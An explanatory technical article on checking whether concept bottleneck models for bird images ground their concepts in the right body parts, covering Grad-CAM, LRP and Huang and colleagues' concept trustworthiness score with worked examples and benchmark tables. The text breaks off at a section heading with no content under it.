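# Judging concept trustworthiness in concept bottleneck models with Grad-CAM maps

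## Concept bottleneck models and Grad-CAM maps

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts human-named concepts from an input, such as "grey forehead" or "white belly" from a photograph of a bird, and then predicts a label, such as the species, from those concepts alone. A person can read the predicted concepts, see how they led to the label, and correct any that are wrong. This assumes that the model's "grey forehead" prediction is related to the bird's forehead. To check, researchers have drawn heat maps over the photograph that mark where the evidence for a concept is supposed to lie, often using Grad-CAM, a technique from 2016. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this check with a concept trustworthiness score, which is roughly the share of cases in which a box around the map's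 peak contains the annotated part of the bird. How much can be concluded from the score depends on what the CBM and the map each compute.

### The two stages

In 2009, before modern neural networks, researchers recognised faces and animals by first predicting attributes and then using them to predict labels. Networks that went straight from pixels to labels soon beat this approach on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived it and gave it its present name. The model is f(g(x)), where the concept predictor g turns an image x into k concept values and the label predictor f predicts the label from those values alone.

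In an example from Huang and colleagues' variant of the concept bottleneck model, the first stage processes a photograph of a Glaucous-winged Gull and gives "white forehead" a probability of 0.82 and "grey wing" a probability of 0.87. The second stage multiplies each value by a weight for the species, 0.97 for the forehead and 0.90 for the wing, and adds up the products over all the concepts. The model gives the species a probability of about 85%. A birder who disagrees about the forehead can overwrite the 0.82 and run the second stage again, which Koh and colleagues call a test-time intervention.

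The two parts are usually trained in one of three ways. Independent training trains g to predict the annotated concepts and f to predict the label from those same annotations. Sequential training trains g the same way, then trains f on g's predictions instead of the annotations. Joint training trains both at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much the concept error counts.

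As λ goes to zero, joint training approaches ordinary training that ignores concepts; as λ goes to infinity, joint training approaches sequential training. On bird photographs, Koh and colleagues measured a species error of 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential one and 19.9% for the joint one, against 17.5% for a standard network. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out a weakness of the independent model, whose label predictor trains on true concepts but then has to use predicted, possibly noisy ones. The choice between independent and sequential training doesn't matter for concept heat maps, because both train g with the same objective. A map of "grey forehead" should differ between them only through randomness in training. Joint training can change the map because the label error also affects g.

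### Why the first stage stays opaque

In the bird models of Koh and colleagues, f is a single linear layer. With 112 concepts and 200 species, it has 22,400 weights, each linking one named concept to one named species, so anyone can look up how much "white forehead" adds to the score for a gull. The first stage is Inception-v3, a deep image network already trained on a large general photo collection, which Koh and colleagues then fine-tuned on the bird photographs. Its internal quantities have no names, and its outputs have names only because each was trained to match a column of labels. The network can use any visual cue that helps it match that column. If most white-headed gulls in the training photographs also have grey wings and pink legs, using the wings and legs as evidence for "white forehead" can reduce the training error.

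The explanation "a gull, because of its white forehead" describes exactly how the model gets from the concept value of 0.82 to the label, but not how it got 0.82 from the image. Huang and colleagues start from this problem. The step from image to concepts is still a black box, and if it is untrustworthy, it undermines the transparent step from concepts to label. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, calls this "selective interpretability". It also distinguishes which concepts a model has and what they mean (concept semantics) from how the model detects them in data (concept grounding), which earlier work tended to conflate. A heat map for "grey forehead" is an attempt to inspect the grounding.

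### The bird photographs and their labels

Much of the evidence comes from a single dataset, *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is labelled with a bounding box around the bird, the locations of 15 body parts, and 312 yes-or-no attributes. The photographs came from a Flickr image search, and workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, filtered them, according to the technical report *CUB 200 2011*. The attributes fall into 28 groups. The "belly colour" group, for instance, has one attribute for each of 15 colours.

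CUB's part locations make it useful for checking maps. Each location is a point, so the dataset gives the forehead's position but not its outline. Many of the attributes name a part, so an attribute's map can be compared with the location of the part it names. Huang and colleagues keep only the attributes that relate to parts.

The attribute labels are noisy because a single crowdworker without birding expertise supplied each one, and two workers could easily describe the same belly as "red" and as "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species. If workers marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". They then dropped every attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which left the 112 concepts that most later CBM work on these birds has used.

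The vote turns instance-level concepts, which annotators assign to each image separately, into class-level concepts, which every image of a species shares. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an approximation. Plumage can differ between males and females of a species, and between young and adult birds. A bird also keeps the label "white belly" in a photograph where a branch hides its belly. CUB records which parts are visible in each image, but Koh and colleagues used this information only to test interventions, not in training. Some researchers hold that class-level labelling determines which part of the image a model uses to predict a concept.

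Their other dataset consists of 36,369 knee x-rays. Radiologists graded each knee individually on ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, so two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different concept labels.

### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Grad-CAM is an attribution method, which means it assigns each part of an input a share in a model's output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it in *Grad-CAM* to explain class predictions such as "tiger cat". They noted that any differentiable output can replace the class score, so the method can also be applied to a concept score.

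A convolutional network turns an image into a feature map, a stack of coarse grids called channels. Each channel has high numbers in the cells where some visual pattern occurs. In VGG, a widely used network of that period, the grids in the last feature map measure 14 by 14 cells. An ordinary CBM then averages each channel over all its cells, a step called average pooling, and computes the concept scores from these averages. Averaging discards the positions of the patterns, so Grad-CAM recovers them from the feature map.

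Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the number in row i and column j of channel k, Z the number of cells in a channel, and $s_c$ the score of concept c before the model converts it to a probability. Computing the map takes five steps.

1. Compute the gradient $\partial s_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell of every channel. This is the rate at which the concept score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
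2. Average the gradients within each channel. The average is the channel's weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

3. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the channels together, cell by cell.
4. Set every negative value to zero, which gives

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the space between cells with weighted averages of their neighbours.

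The product is a localization map, a grid over the image that shows where the evidence for one concept is said to lie.

Step 4 deliberately discards negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the features that raise the score, and they reasoned that negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. For a concept like "grey forehead", a negative cell would be evidence against grey, and the finished map leaves it out. They support the choice with an experiment on locating objects in ImageNet photographs, where removing step 4 raised the localization error from about 60% to 75%. This is a good argument for step 4 when the aim is to find the object, but a weaker one when the aim is to show everything that moved the score.

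### What Grad-CAM++ changes

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) object to the plain average in step 2. They give an imaginary network with three channels of 80 cells, where the object's pattern fills 15 cells in one channel, 4 in another and 2 in the last. If each of those cells has a gradient of 1 and all the others have 0, the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. A part of the object that covers few cells therefore nearly vanishes from the map, although each of its cells affects the score as much as a cell in a larger part. As a result, Grad-CAM tends to miss one of two dogs in a photograph, or to cover only parts of a snake.

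Their remedy replaces the plain average by a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\,\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

Here Y is the exponential of the score, which they chose because it makes the higher derivatives easy to compute. Writing $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the score itself, the coefficient for each cell in a network of the usual kind is

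$$a^k_{ij} = \frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2(g^k_{ij})^2 + (g^k_{ij})^3\sum_{m,n}A^k_{mn}}$$

If every coefficient equals 1/Z, the sum becomes Grad-CAM's average, except for the treatment of negative gradients. Grad-CAM++ keeps Grad-CAM's weighted sum of channels, removal of negative values and enlargement of the map. In their work on CBMs, Huang and colleagues use Grad-CAM for their opening illustration and Grad-CAM++ for the scores of earlier models in their benchmark.

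### A worked example

For example, a feature map might have two channels of 2 by 2 cells. Channel 1 has a 4 in the top-left cell, channel 2 has a 2 in the bottom-right cell, and every other cell is zero. The model averages each channel and combines the averages using concept weights of 1 and 3.

The channel averages are 4/4 = 1 and 2/4 = 0.5, so the concept score is 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Raising any cell of channel 1 by one unit raises that channel's average by 0.25 and the score by 0.25. The same change in channel 2 raises the score by 0.75. Each channel's gradient is the same in all four cells, so the Grad-CAM weights, which are the average gradients, are 0.25 and 0.75. The map is therefore 0.25 × 4 = 1 in the top-left cell and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 in the bottom-right.

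The peak is at the bottom right, even though the largest activation is at the top left. The two map values also add up to 2.5, which is the score. When a network uses average pooling and one linear layer with no constant term, the map values, before negative ones are removed, always add up to the score. Selvaraju and colleagues prove the result behind this, that for such networks the Grad-CAM weights equal the network's output weights up to a constant factor.

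Grad-CAM++ leaves the peak in the same place but narrows the gap between the top-left and bottom-right cells. Because the gradients are constant within each channel, the method's cell-by-cell coefficients are too, so it can only rebalance whole channels. The coefficients are 1/3 for channel 1 and 2/7 for channel 2. Ignoring a factor shared by all cells, the map's values are about 1.33 at the top left and 1.71 at the bottom right.

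Suppose the model also has a third channel that counts against the concept, with a 2 in the bottom-right cell and a concept weight of −2. Its Grad-CAM weight is −0.5, so it subtracts 1 from the bottom-right cell, leaving 0.5, and Grad-CAM's peak moves to the top left. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients at the start, so it gives the new channel no weight, and its map for the same model and image still peaks in the opposite corner, at the bottom right.

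### Four questions about one prediction

In the earlier version with two channels, the concept might be "grey forehead". The bird does have a grey forehead, which lies in the top-left quarter of the photograph, and its belly lies in the bottom-right quarter.

The concept prediction is accurate in this example, since a score of 2.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.92. Koh and colleagues found an average concept error of 3 to 3.5% on CUB for all three ways of training. This error rate makes the models look a little better than they are, because about nine in ten labels are "absent", so a predictor that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. They add in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy when the validation images contain the same correlations.

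The map is in the wrong place because its peak lies over the belly. This judgment rests on the expectation, stated by Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, that a wing concept should correspond to the wing. Testing this requires a map and an annotated part point. Despite its name, the trustworthiness score of Huang and colleagues is a test of this kind.

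Map faithfulness is whether the map shows what the model used. It is separate from location. A procedure that painted every bird's head red whatever the model computed would do very well on location for forehead concepts but would not be faithful at all. In the example, the map is faithful at the level of the feature map, because setting the bottom-right cell to zero lowers the score by 1.5 and setting the top-left cell to zero lowers it by 1, exactly as the map shows. Whether this carries over to the photograph is less certain. Enlarging the grid assumes that the bottom-right cell stands for the bottom-right of the image, but in a deep network a cell can draw on pixels from far outside its own patch. Huang and colleagues write that nothing guarantees the alignment.

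Even if all the evidence lay in the top-left cell and the map showed this faithfully, the score might not track the named concept. It might respond instead to the shape of the bill or to a dark stripe through the eye, if birds with grey foreheads in the training photographs happen to have them. Testing this would require the same bird with a white forehead, or a grey forehead on a bird with a different bill. If the score stayed at 2.5 after someone repainted the forehead white, it would depend on something in that cell other than the forehead's grey colour.

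## The first saliency studies of concept predictions

Within a year of the paper by Koh and colleagues, researchers began checking which parts of an image a CBM uses to predict a concept. In 2021 Margeloiu and colleagues drew maps for models trained on the bird photographs and concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, also drew maps, using a different network and attribution method, and measured how far the maps were from the correct part. Neither group used Grad-CAM. Their maps trace predictions back to the pixels, which gives finer detail but also more noise.

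### Mapping a concept onto pixels

Margeloiu and colleagues used three attribution methods. The simplest is the plain gradient, $M_c(x) = \partial s_c/\partial x$, which measures how quickly the concept score $s_c$ changes as each pixel changes. Grad-CAM also differentiates the concept score, but with respect to the coarse cells of a feature map.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that noisy pixel gradients can differ sharply between two versions of an image that look identical to a person. Their method, also called SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times, makes a gradient map of each noisy copy and averages the maps. They judged the results by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them with.

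A gradient can also be zero for a feature that strongly affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone raised the output. Similarly, a gradient map of "striped wing" could miss a wing whose stripes are already so clear that more striping would not raise the concept's score.

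Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, turns it gradually into the real image, and adds up the gradients along the way. The share of pixel i is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the share is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole rise in the output. The pixels' shares always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

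The choice of baseline affects the map. A pixel that matches the baseline gets a share of zero, so a black baseline would hide black feathers. Margeloiu and colleagues avoided this problem in their wing maps by using random noise as the baseline. But the map then accounts for the difference between a bird and noise, which is broader than the difference between a striped wing and a plain one. This may partly explain why their Integrated Gradients maps cover so much of the bird.

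### Wing patterns and leg colours

The maps were part of a wider test of whether CBMs work as intended. Margeloiu and colleagues also trained models on the knee x-rays with one concept in the bottleneck instead of ten. A joint model predicted the arthritis grade with a root mean square error of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept. A predictor that received the true value of the same concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The joint model could do better only by encoding extra information about the grade in its concept value. Researchers now call this concept leakage. The independent models, whose concept predictors never receive the label error, had errors close to those of the predictor that received the true values.

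The bird maps were no more diffuse after joint training than after independent training, although a concept value that also carries information about the label could well draw on the whole image. For "wing pattern", Margeloiu and colleagues averaged separate maps for the solid, spotted and striped patterns, and the result covered the entire bird in both models. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg in either model. Their maps for "bill shape" concentrated on areas outside the bill. Since the independent model behaved in the same way, the label error in joint training can't be the whole cause.

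These maps only weakly support the general claim that no concept corresponded to anything meaningful. The published pictures cover three kinds of concept, and all come from training photographs on which both models had predicted the concept correctly. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, describe the pictures as qualitative examples. Margeloiu and colleagues did not count how often a map landed on the right part, so a reader can't tell whether the pictures are typical. Averaging the maps also makes them harder to interpret. On a bird with striped wings, the "solid" and "spotted" maps are for patterns the bird doesn't have, and it isn't obvious where the evidence for a missing pattern should lie.

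Margeloiu and colleagues write that existing saliency methods may be "ill-equipped to study attribution for concept bottlenecks", and they ask for better ones. This caveat is in tension with their conclusion, because if the methods are unsuitable, a map that misses the leg is weak evidence that the model ignored the leg.

*Concept Activation Regions* (2022), which proposes a way to explain ordinary networks through concepts, reports a similar result. It shows saliency maps of bird images that highlight pixels outside the breast for a breast concept, and notes that this seems to happen even in CBMs. It suggests training concept classifiers on images in which the relevant part is outlined.

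### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Furby and colleagues objected that the 2021 study did not indicate what the models might be using instead of the named part. They trained four CBMs on the same 112 class-level concepts, each with VGG-16 as the concept predictor. One was independent, one was sequential, and two were joint, one with a sigmoid (which maps a score to the range 0 to 1) between the stages and one without. The independent and sequential models share a concept predictor, so there were only three concept predictors to inspect. Concept accuracy ranged from 94.87% to 96.85% and species accuracy from 75.35% to 78.75%.

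For most of their maps they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP treats the score as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and hands it back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. At each step, a neuron k divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

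$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron i and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to k. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

In the three-channel example used earlier for Grad-CAM, the channels contributed 1, 1.5 and −1 to a concept score of 1.5, and this rule assigns them the same amounts of relevance. The map therefore matches Grad-CAM's, with its peak at the top left. Unlike Grad-CAM, LRP keeps negative relevance, which Furby and colleagues show in blue, with positive relevance in red.

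Another rule, alpha-1, beta-0, divides the relevance among the positive contributions only. The top-left cell then gets 1.5 × 1/2.5 = 0.6 and the bottom-right cell gets 0.9, so the peak moves to the opposite corner. Both results add up to 1.5, but Bach and colleagues warn that conserving the total neither determines a unique map nor guarantees a meaningful one. Furby and colleagues combined several rules, as LRP users often do. They used alpha-1, beta-0 for the seven convolutional layers nearest the image, the basic rule with a small stabilising term for the next six, and the basic rule alone for the last three.

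### Eyes and hidden bills

The LRP maps generally spread over the whole bird, regardless of how Furby and colleagues had trained the model. The eye stood out most often, with strongly positive or negative relevance. Concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps. For a photograph of a Bewick's wren, the independent model predicted 0.9973 for "brown crown" and 0.9980 for "pointed wings", and the two maps looked alike even though one concept belongs on the head and the other on the wings. Furby and colleagues infer that the model probably uses the same image features to predict different concepts.

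A few maps did fall in the right place. In one joint model, the map for "dagger-shaped bill" on an elegant tern matched what a person would expect, but some of the other concepts had maps over the same area. This is a good reason to compare the maps of several concepts before trusting any one of them.

The eye is a small spot of high contrast, so an attribution method might highlight it even if the model made little use of it. A later experiment makes that explanation less likely. Saralajew and colleagues built a CBM that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could locate the evidence without an attribution method. They trained it on class-level labels and counted a location as correct if its distance from the annotated point was within 15% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box. The location was correct in 80% of cases for head concepts but only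 18% for body concepts, because the model mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. Their model differs considerably from the VGG-16 models, but it also depended heavily on the head.

Furby and colleagues also have evidence that needs no map at all. In a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, the models predicted "bill shorter than head" although the bill was not visible. The prediction counted as correct because every photograph of the species carries that label. Whatever the models used, it can't have been the bill. This is only one photograph, but it's stronger evidence than any of the heat maps. Furby and colleagues suspected that class-level labels were partly to blame, and Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) later made that case in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*

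They also ran LRP on the second stage, from the species back to the concepts, and found the results closer to human reasoning. In the independent model and the joint model with a sigmoid, positive relevance went only to concepts that the model had predicted as present. This is partly because the sigmoid gives an absent concept a value near zero, and under the basic rule an input of zero receives no relevance whatever its weight. In the two models without a sigmoid, present concepts often received negative relevance and absent ones positive relevance. Furby and colleagues do not determine why.

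### The distance pointing game

To go beyond individual pictures, Furby and colleagues adapted an existing test called the pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). The original test takes the highest point of a map and counts a hit if it lies on the right object, with a margin of 15 pixels. It needs the outline of the object or a box around it, but CUB gives only a point for each bird part. Furby and colleagues therefore measured the distance from the map's peak to that point and averaged it over the photographs:

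$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert m_n - p_n\rVert$$

Here $m_n$ is the peak of the map for photograph $n$ and $p_n$ is the annotated point. They call this the distance pointing game. They applied it only to the independent model, which had the highest concept accuracy, and compared three attribution methods on the validation photographs.

With LRP, the average distance between the map's peak and the part was around 100 pixels, about a third of the width of the 299 × 299 pixel images. The same model predicted concepts with 96.85% accuracy, so a model can predict concepts accurately even when its maps peak far from the parts.

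It's harder to judge how bad an error of 100 pixels is, because Furby and colleagues set no threshold for success. They say only that a peak at this distance could still fall outside the concept. On a large bird that fills the frame, a peak 100 pixels from the wing's annotated point might still be on the wing, but the same error for a forehead would almost certainly be a miss. An average can also hide a mix of near hits and very distant misses. Furby and colleagues looked separately at the shortest 10% of distances, but only to check whether the attribution methods kept the same order, which they did.

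A comparison with guessing would have helped. The original pointing game included one, and always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on one of its two photo collections, so a good score there is less impressive than it sounds. In a 299-pixel square image, the centre would be about 114 pixels from the part points on average if they were scattered evenly. Photographers tend to put the bird near the middle, so the average for CUB is probably lower. By this rough calculation, the LRP peaks may have been no closer to the parts than the centre of the image was.

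The result also depended on the attribution method. Plain gradients gave about the same average distance as LRP, while Integrated Gradients, combined with SmoothGrad's averaging, gave distances about a third larger for most bird parts. Furby and colleagues attribute LRP's advantage over Integrated Gradients to LRP grouping relevance into regions, whereas Integrated Gradients assigns it pixel by pixel. This can't be the full explanation, because plain gradients also work pixel by pixel and did about as well as LRP.

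The model and the photographs were the same in all three comparisons, so the extra third came from the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that errors of the model are hard to separate from errors of the method. The method with the shortest distance isn't necessarily the one that represents the model most accurately, because if the model uses the wrong region, a method that correctly shows this should score badly in this game. The 100-pixel distance therefore measures the CBM and LRP together, and can't by itself show how much of the error comes from each.

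## The concept trustworthiness score and what it found

Huang and colleagues open their 2024 paper with a photograph of a bird. An ordinary CBM gives the concept "forehead::gray" a probability of 86.4% for this photograph, but the Grad-CAM map for the concept is concentrated on the bird's underside. When they remove the bird's head from the photograph, the probability falls only to 82.7%.

The two observations are more convincing together than either would be alone. A map over the belly could be a Grad-CAM error, but the second test doesn't use Grad-CAM, and it too suggests that the model hardly needed the head. Removing the head had a slightly larger effect than the drop from 86.4% to 82.7% suggests, because it cut the odds by a quarter, from about 6.4:1 to 4.8:1. The example also doesn't test removing the underside. If that had made the probability collapse, it would have confirmed that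 the map had found the evidence the model used.

That example covers only one bird and one concept. Huang and colleagues criticize earlier work on the problem for offering only example pictures, or a simple metric for one CBM on one backbone (the image network that the concept predictor is built on). They designed the concept trustworthiness score so that anyone could compute it for many kinds of CBM and many backbones.

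### From a map to a score

The calculation has five steps.

1. Make a localization map for concept c on image x. If the CBM doesn't produce such maps itself, use an attribution method such as Grad-CAM.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the image.
3. Find the highest point of the enlarged map and centre a box of 90 by 90 pixels on it.
4. Check whether the annotated part that the concept names lies inside the box. Record 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
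5. Average these results over all the images that contain the concept, then average the resulting rates over all the concepts.

In symbols,

$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x\in I_c}\mathbb{1}\{r^{gt}_c(x)\subseteq r_c(x)\}$$

Here C is the number of concepts, $I_c$ is the set of images that contain concept c, $r_c(x)$ is the box, and $r^{gt}_c(x)$ is the annotated location of the part. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The score runs from 0 to 1, and Huang and colleagues report it as a percentage.

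Like the distance pointing game of Furby and colleagues, the score uses only the peak of the map, but it adds a threshold for success. A score of 25% means that, averaged over concepts, the part was inside the box in a quarter of cases.

The box comes from an earlier benchmark by the same first author. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) studied networks that classify an image by comparing its patches with learned patterns called prototypes. They drew a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the peak of each prototype's map and recorded which bird parts fell inside. A prototype counted as consistent if the same part fell inside its box in at least 80% of the test images of its species, and the score was the share of prototypes that passed. The trustworthiness score averages the raw rates without an 80% cutoff,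 so a low score can't be read as the share of individual concepts that are trustworthy.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has two concepts, "grey forehead" and "white belly", and images of 224 by 224 pixels. Four photographs contain a grey forehead and two contain a white belly. A part lies inside the box if it is at most 45 pixels from the peak both horizontally and vertically.

| Concept | Photo | Peak of map | Part point | Horizontal gap | Vertical gap | Result |
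|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey forehead | A | (120, 70) | (150, 50) | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| Grey forehead | B | (110, 150) | (60, 45) | 50 | 105 | 0 |
| Grey forehead | C | (90, 100) | (130, 60) | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Grey forehead | D | (100, 120) | (104, 72) | 4 | 48 | 0 |
| White belly | A | (112, 130) | (118, 140) | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| White belly | E | (100, 140) | (125, 150) | 25 | 10 | 1 |

The rate for "grey forehead" is 2/4 = 0.5, and the rate for "white belly" is 2/2 = 1. The score is the average of these rates, 0.75, so a concept that appears in few photographs affects the score as much as a common one. Pooling all six cases would instead give 4/6, or about 0.67.

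Photos C and D show that the square box allows a greater distance diagonally than vertically. In photo C, the peak is about 57 pixels from the forehead in a straight line but passes because the forehead is near a corner of the box. In photo D, the peak is only about 48 pixels away but misses because nearly all of that distance is vertical.

### How the part and the image size are defined

The formula requires the annotated part to be a region wholly inside the box, but CUB gives each part's location as a single point. The paper's main text doesn't explain how Huang and colleagues reconcile the two. The code could show how, but the paper's repository, *ProtoCBM* by hqhQAQ, contains only a notice that the complete code is coming soon.

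The earlier benchmark by Huang, Xue and colleagues (2023) is the best guide to what "region" means in the formula. In its supplement, each part is shown as a coloured point and counts as covered when that point is inside the box. If the later score works the same way, the region is a single point. This is somewhat uncertain, because Huang and colleagues combined part points with outlines of the birds to decide which pixels to blank out in a separate experiment in the 2024 paper.

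The main text of the 2024 paper doesn't give the input size either, but it was very probably 224 by 224 pixels, in which case the 90-pixel box covers 16% of the image. The supplement to the earlier work describes a transformer backbone, DeiT, that divides each image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches. DeiT's patches normally measure 16 by 16 pixels, which makes the image 224 pixels wide. For the other backbones, the supplement gives early feature maps of 56 by 56 cells, the size a standard ResNet produces from a 224-pixel image.

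Huang and colleagues also don't state in their main text how the check handles concepts that correspond to more than one point. CUB marks the left and right wings separately, and attributes such as "upperparts colour" span several of its parts. Accepting either wing makes a pass easier than requiring one particular wing, and requiring both would make it much harder. Saralajew and colleagues, who adapted the check in 2026, compare the peak with the nearest visible point of the pair for wings, legs and eyes. They link "upperparts" to the back and the crown, and "underparts" to the belly and the breast.

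### The design of the benchmark

Huang and colleagues built the benchmark mainly on CUB. They cropped each photograph to the bounding box around the bird and resized the crops to a common size. Otherwise, if a bird were small in the photograph, the box for one concept could cover most of its body and overlap the regions for other concepts.

Cropping makes the score more comparable between photographs, but it also means that the models worked under easier conditions than usual. One of the older models in the benchmark, the post-hoc CBM, reached a species accuracy of 77.3% on the crops with a small ResNet backbone. With the same backbone, it reached 58.8% under the settings in its released code, which uses uncropped photographs and only part of the training data.

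The restriction to part-related concepts excludes attributes of the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues, who made a similar selection, left out size, overall shape and primary colour, none of which has a single place on the body where a map should peak.

The benchmark covers eight backbones, all pretrained on ImageNet. Five are convolutional networks: ResNets with 18, 34 and 152 layers, and DenseNets with 121 and 161 layers. The other three, DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and Swin-S, are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them.

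Besides their own model, ProtoCBM, Huang and colleagues tested four older ones. The vanilla CBM is Koh and colleagues' model. The Hard CBM, from 2022, passes only yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor, so that intermediate values can't carry extra information about the label. The Label-free CBM, from 2023, reduces the need for human labels by getting its concepts from GPT-3, a language model, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The post-hoc CBM (PCBM), also from 2023, turns a trained network into a CBM. It represents each concept as a direction in the network's feature space and measures how far an image's features lie along that direction.

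None of the four older models produces its own concept maps, so Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, which performed best among the several Grad-CAM methods they compared. This choice favours the older models, since another method would presumably have given them lower scores.

### Scores of the four older models

The table gives the trustworthiness scores that Huang and colleagues report, in percent.

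| Backbone | Vanilla CBM | Hard CBM | Label-free CBM | PCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.6 | 26.4 | 29.5 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 32.3 | 36.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 18.9 | 20.6 | 28.1 | 40.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.6 | 28.1 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 26.2 | 20.7 | 28.9 | 40.5 |
| DeiT-Ti | 13.7 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 16.2 |
| DeiT-S | 12.4 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 10.7 |
| Swin-S | 11.7 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 12.7 |

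The vanilla CBM scored between 11.7% and 26.2%, the Hard CBM between 10.4% and 28.1%, and the Label-free CBM between 12.0% and 32.3%. The best result for any older model was PCBM's 46.4% on DenseNet-121, which still means the box missed the part more than half the time.

The models differ clearly on the convolutional backbones, where their average scores are 22.7% for the vanilla CBM, 24.2% for the Hard CBM, 30.1% for the Label-free CBM and 39.6% for PCBM. On the three transformers, the averages lie between 12.6% and 14.9%, and PCBM no longer leads. Huang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so small differences, such as the half point between the vanilla and Hard CBMs on DeiT-S, may be due to chance.

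High species accuracy did not go with a high trustworthiness score. The vanilla CBM was most accurate on Swin-S, at 81.5%, where its trustworthiness score was lowest. In the earlier benchmark of part-prototype networks, by contrast, Huang and colleagues had found that more accurate models were generally more consistent. This makes sense if a prototype has to match the same body part in different birds for the classification to work. That requirement does not apply to a CBM with class-level labels, because any cue that identifies the species also predicts the species' concepts.

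Huang and colleagues speculate that average pooling causes the older models' low scores. Pooling mixes features from all over the image before the model predicts any concept, which makes it easy to learn a concept from an unrelated region. Their table shows that this can't be the only cause. On ResNet-152, PCBM scored more than twice as high as the vanilla CBM, although the explanation applies to both. Moving from ResNet-18 to the deeper ResNet-152 also lowered the vanilla CBM's score from 22.6% to 18.9% but raised PCBM's from 34.1% to 40.1%. One difference between the models is that PCBM gets its concepts from a network that is already trained, whereas the vanilla CBM trains its image features to predict the concept labels. The benchmark doesn't test whether this difference explains the scores.

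Huang and colleagues conclude from the vanilla CBM's range of scores that most of its concepts are not trustworthy. The score doesn't directly measure this, because it averages the concepts' pass rates rather than counting trustworthy concepts. An average of 25% could mean that every concept passes in a quarter of its images, or that a quarter of the concepts always pass and the rest never do. In the second case, a user could rely on the location of some concepts and ignore the others.

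The conclusion does follow if "trustworthy" is meant as strictly as "consistent" was in the earlier benchmark. If a concept must pass in at least 80% of its images, then at most 33% of the concepts can qualify when the average is 26.2%, because a third of the concepts with rates of 80% would already account for the whole average. For PCBM's best result, up to 58% of the concepts could qualify by the same reasoning, so the average alone doesn't rule out that most of them were in the right place.

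### What guessing would score

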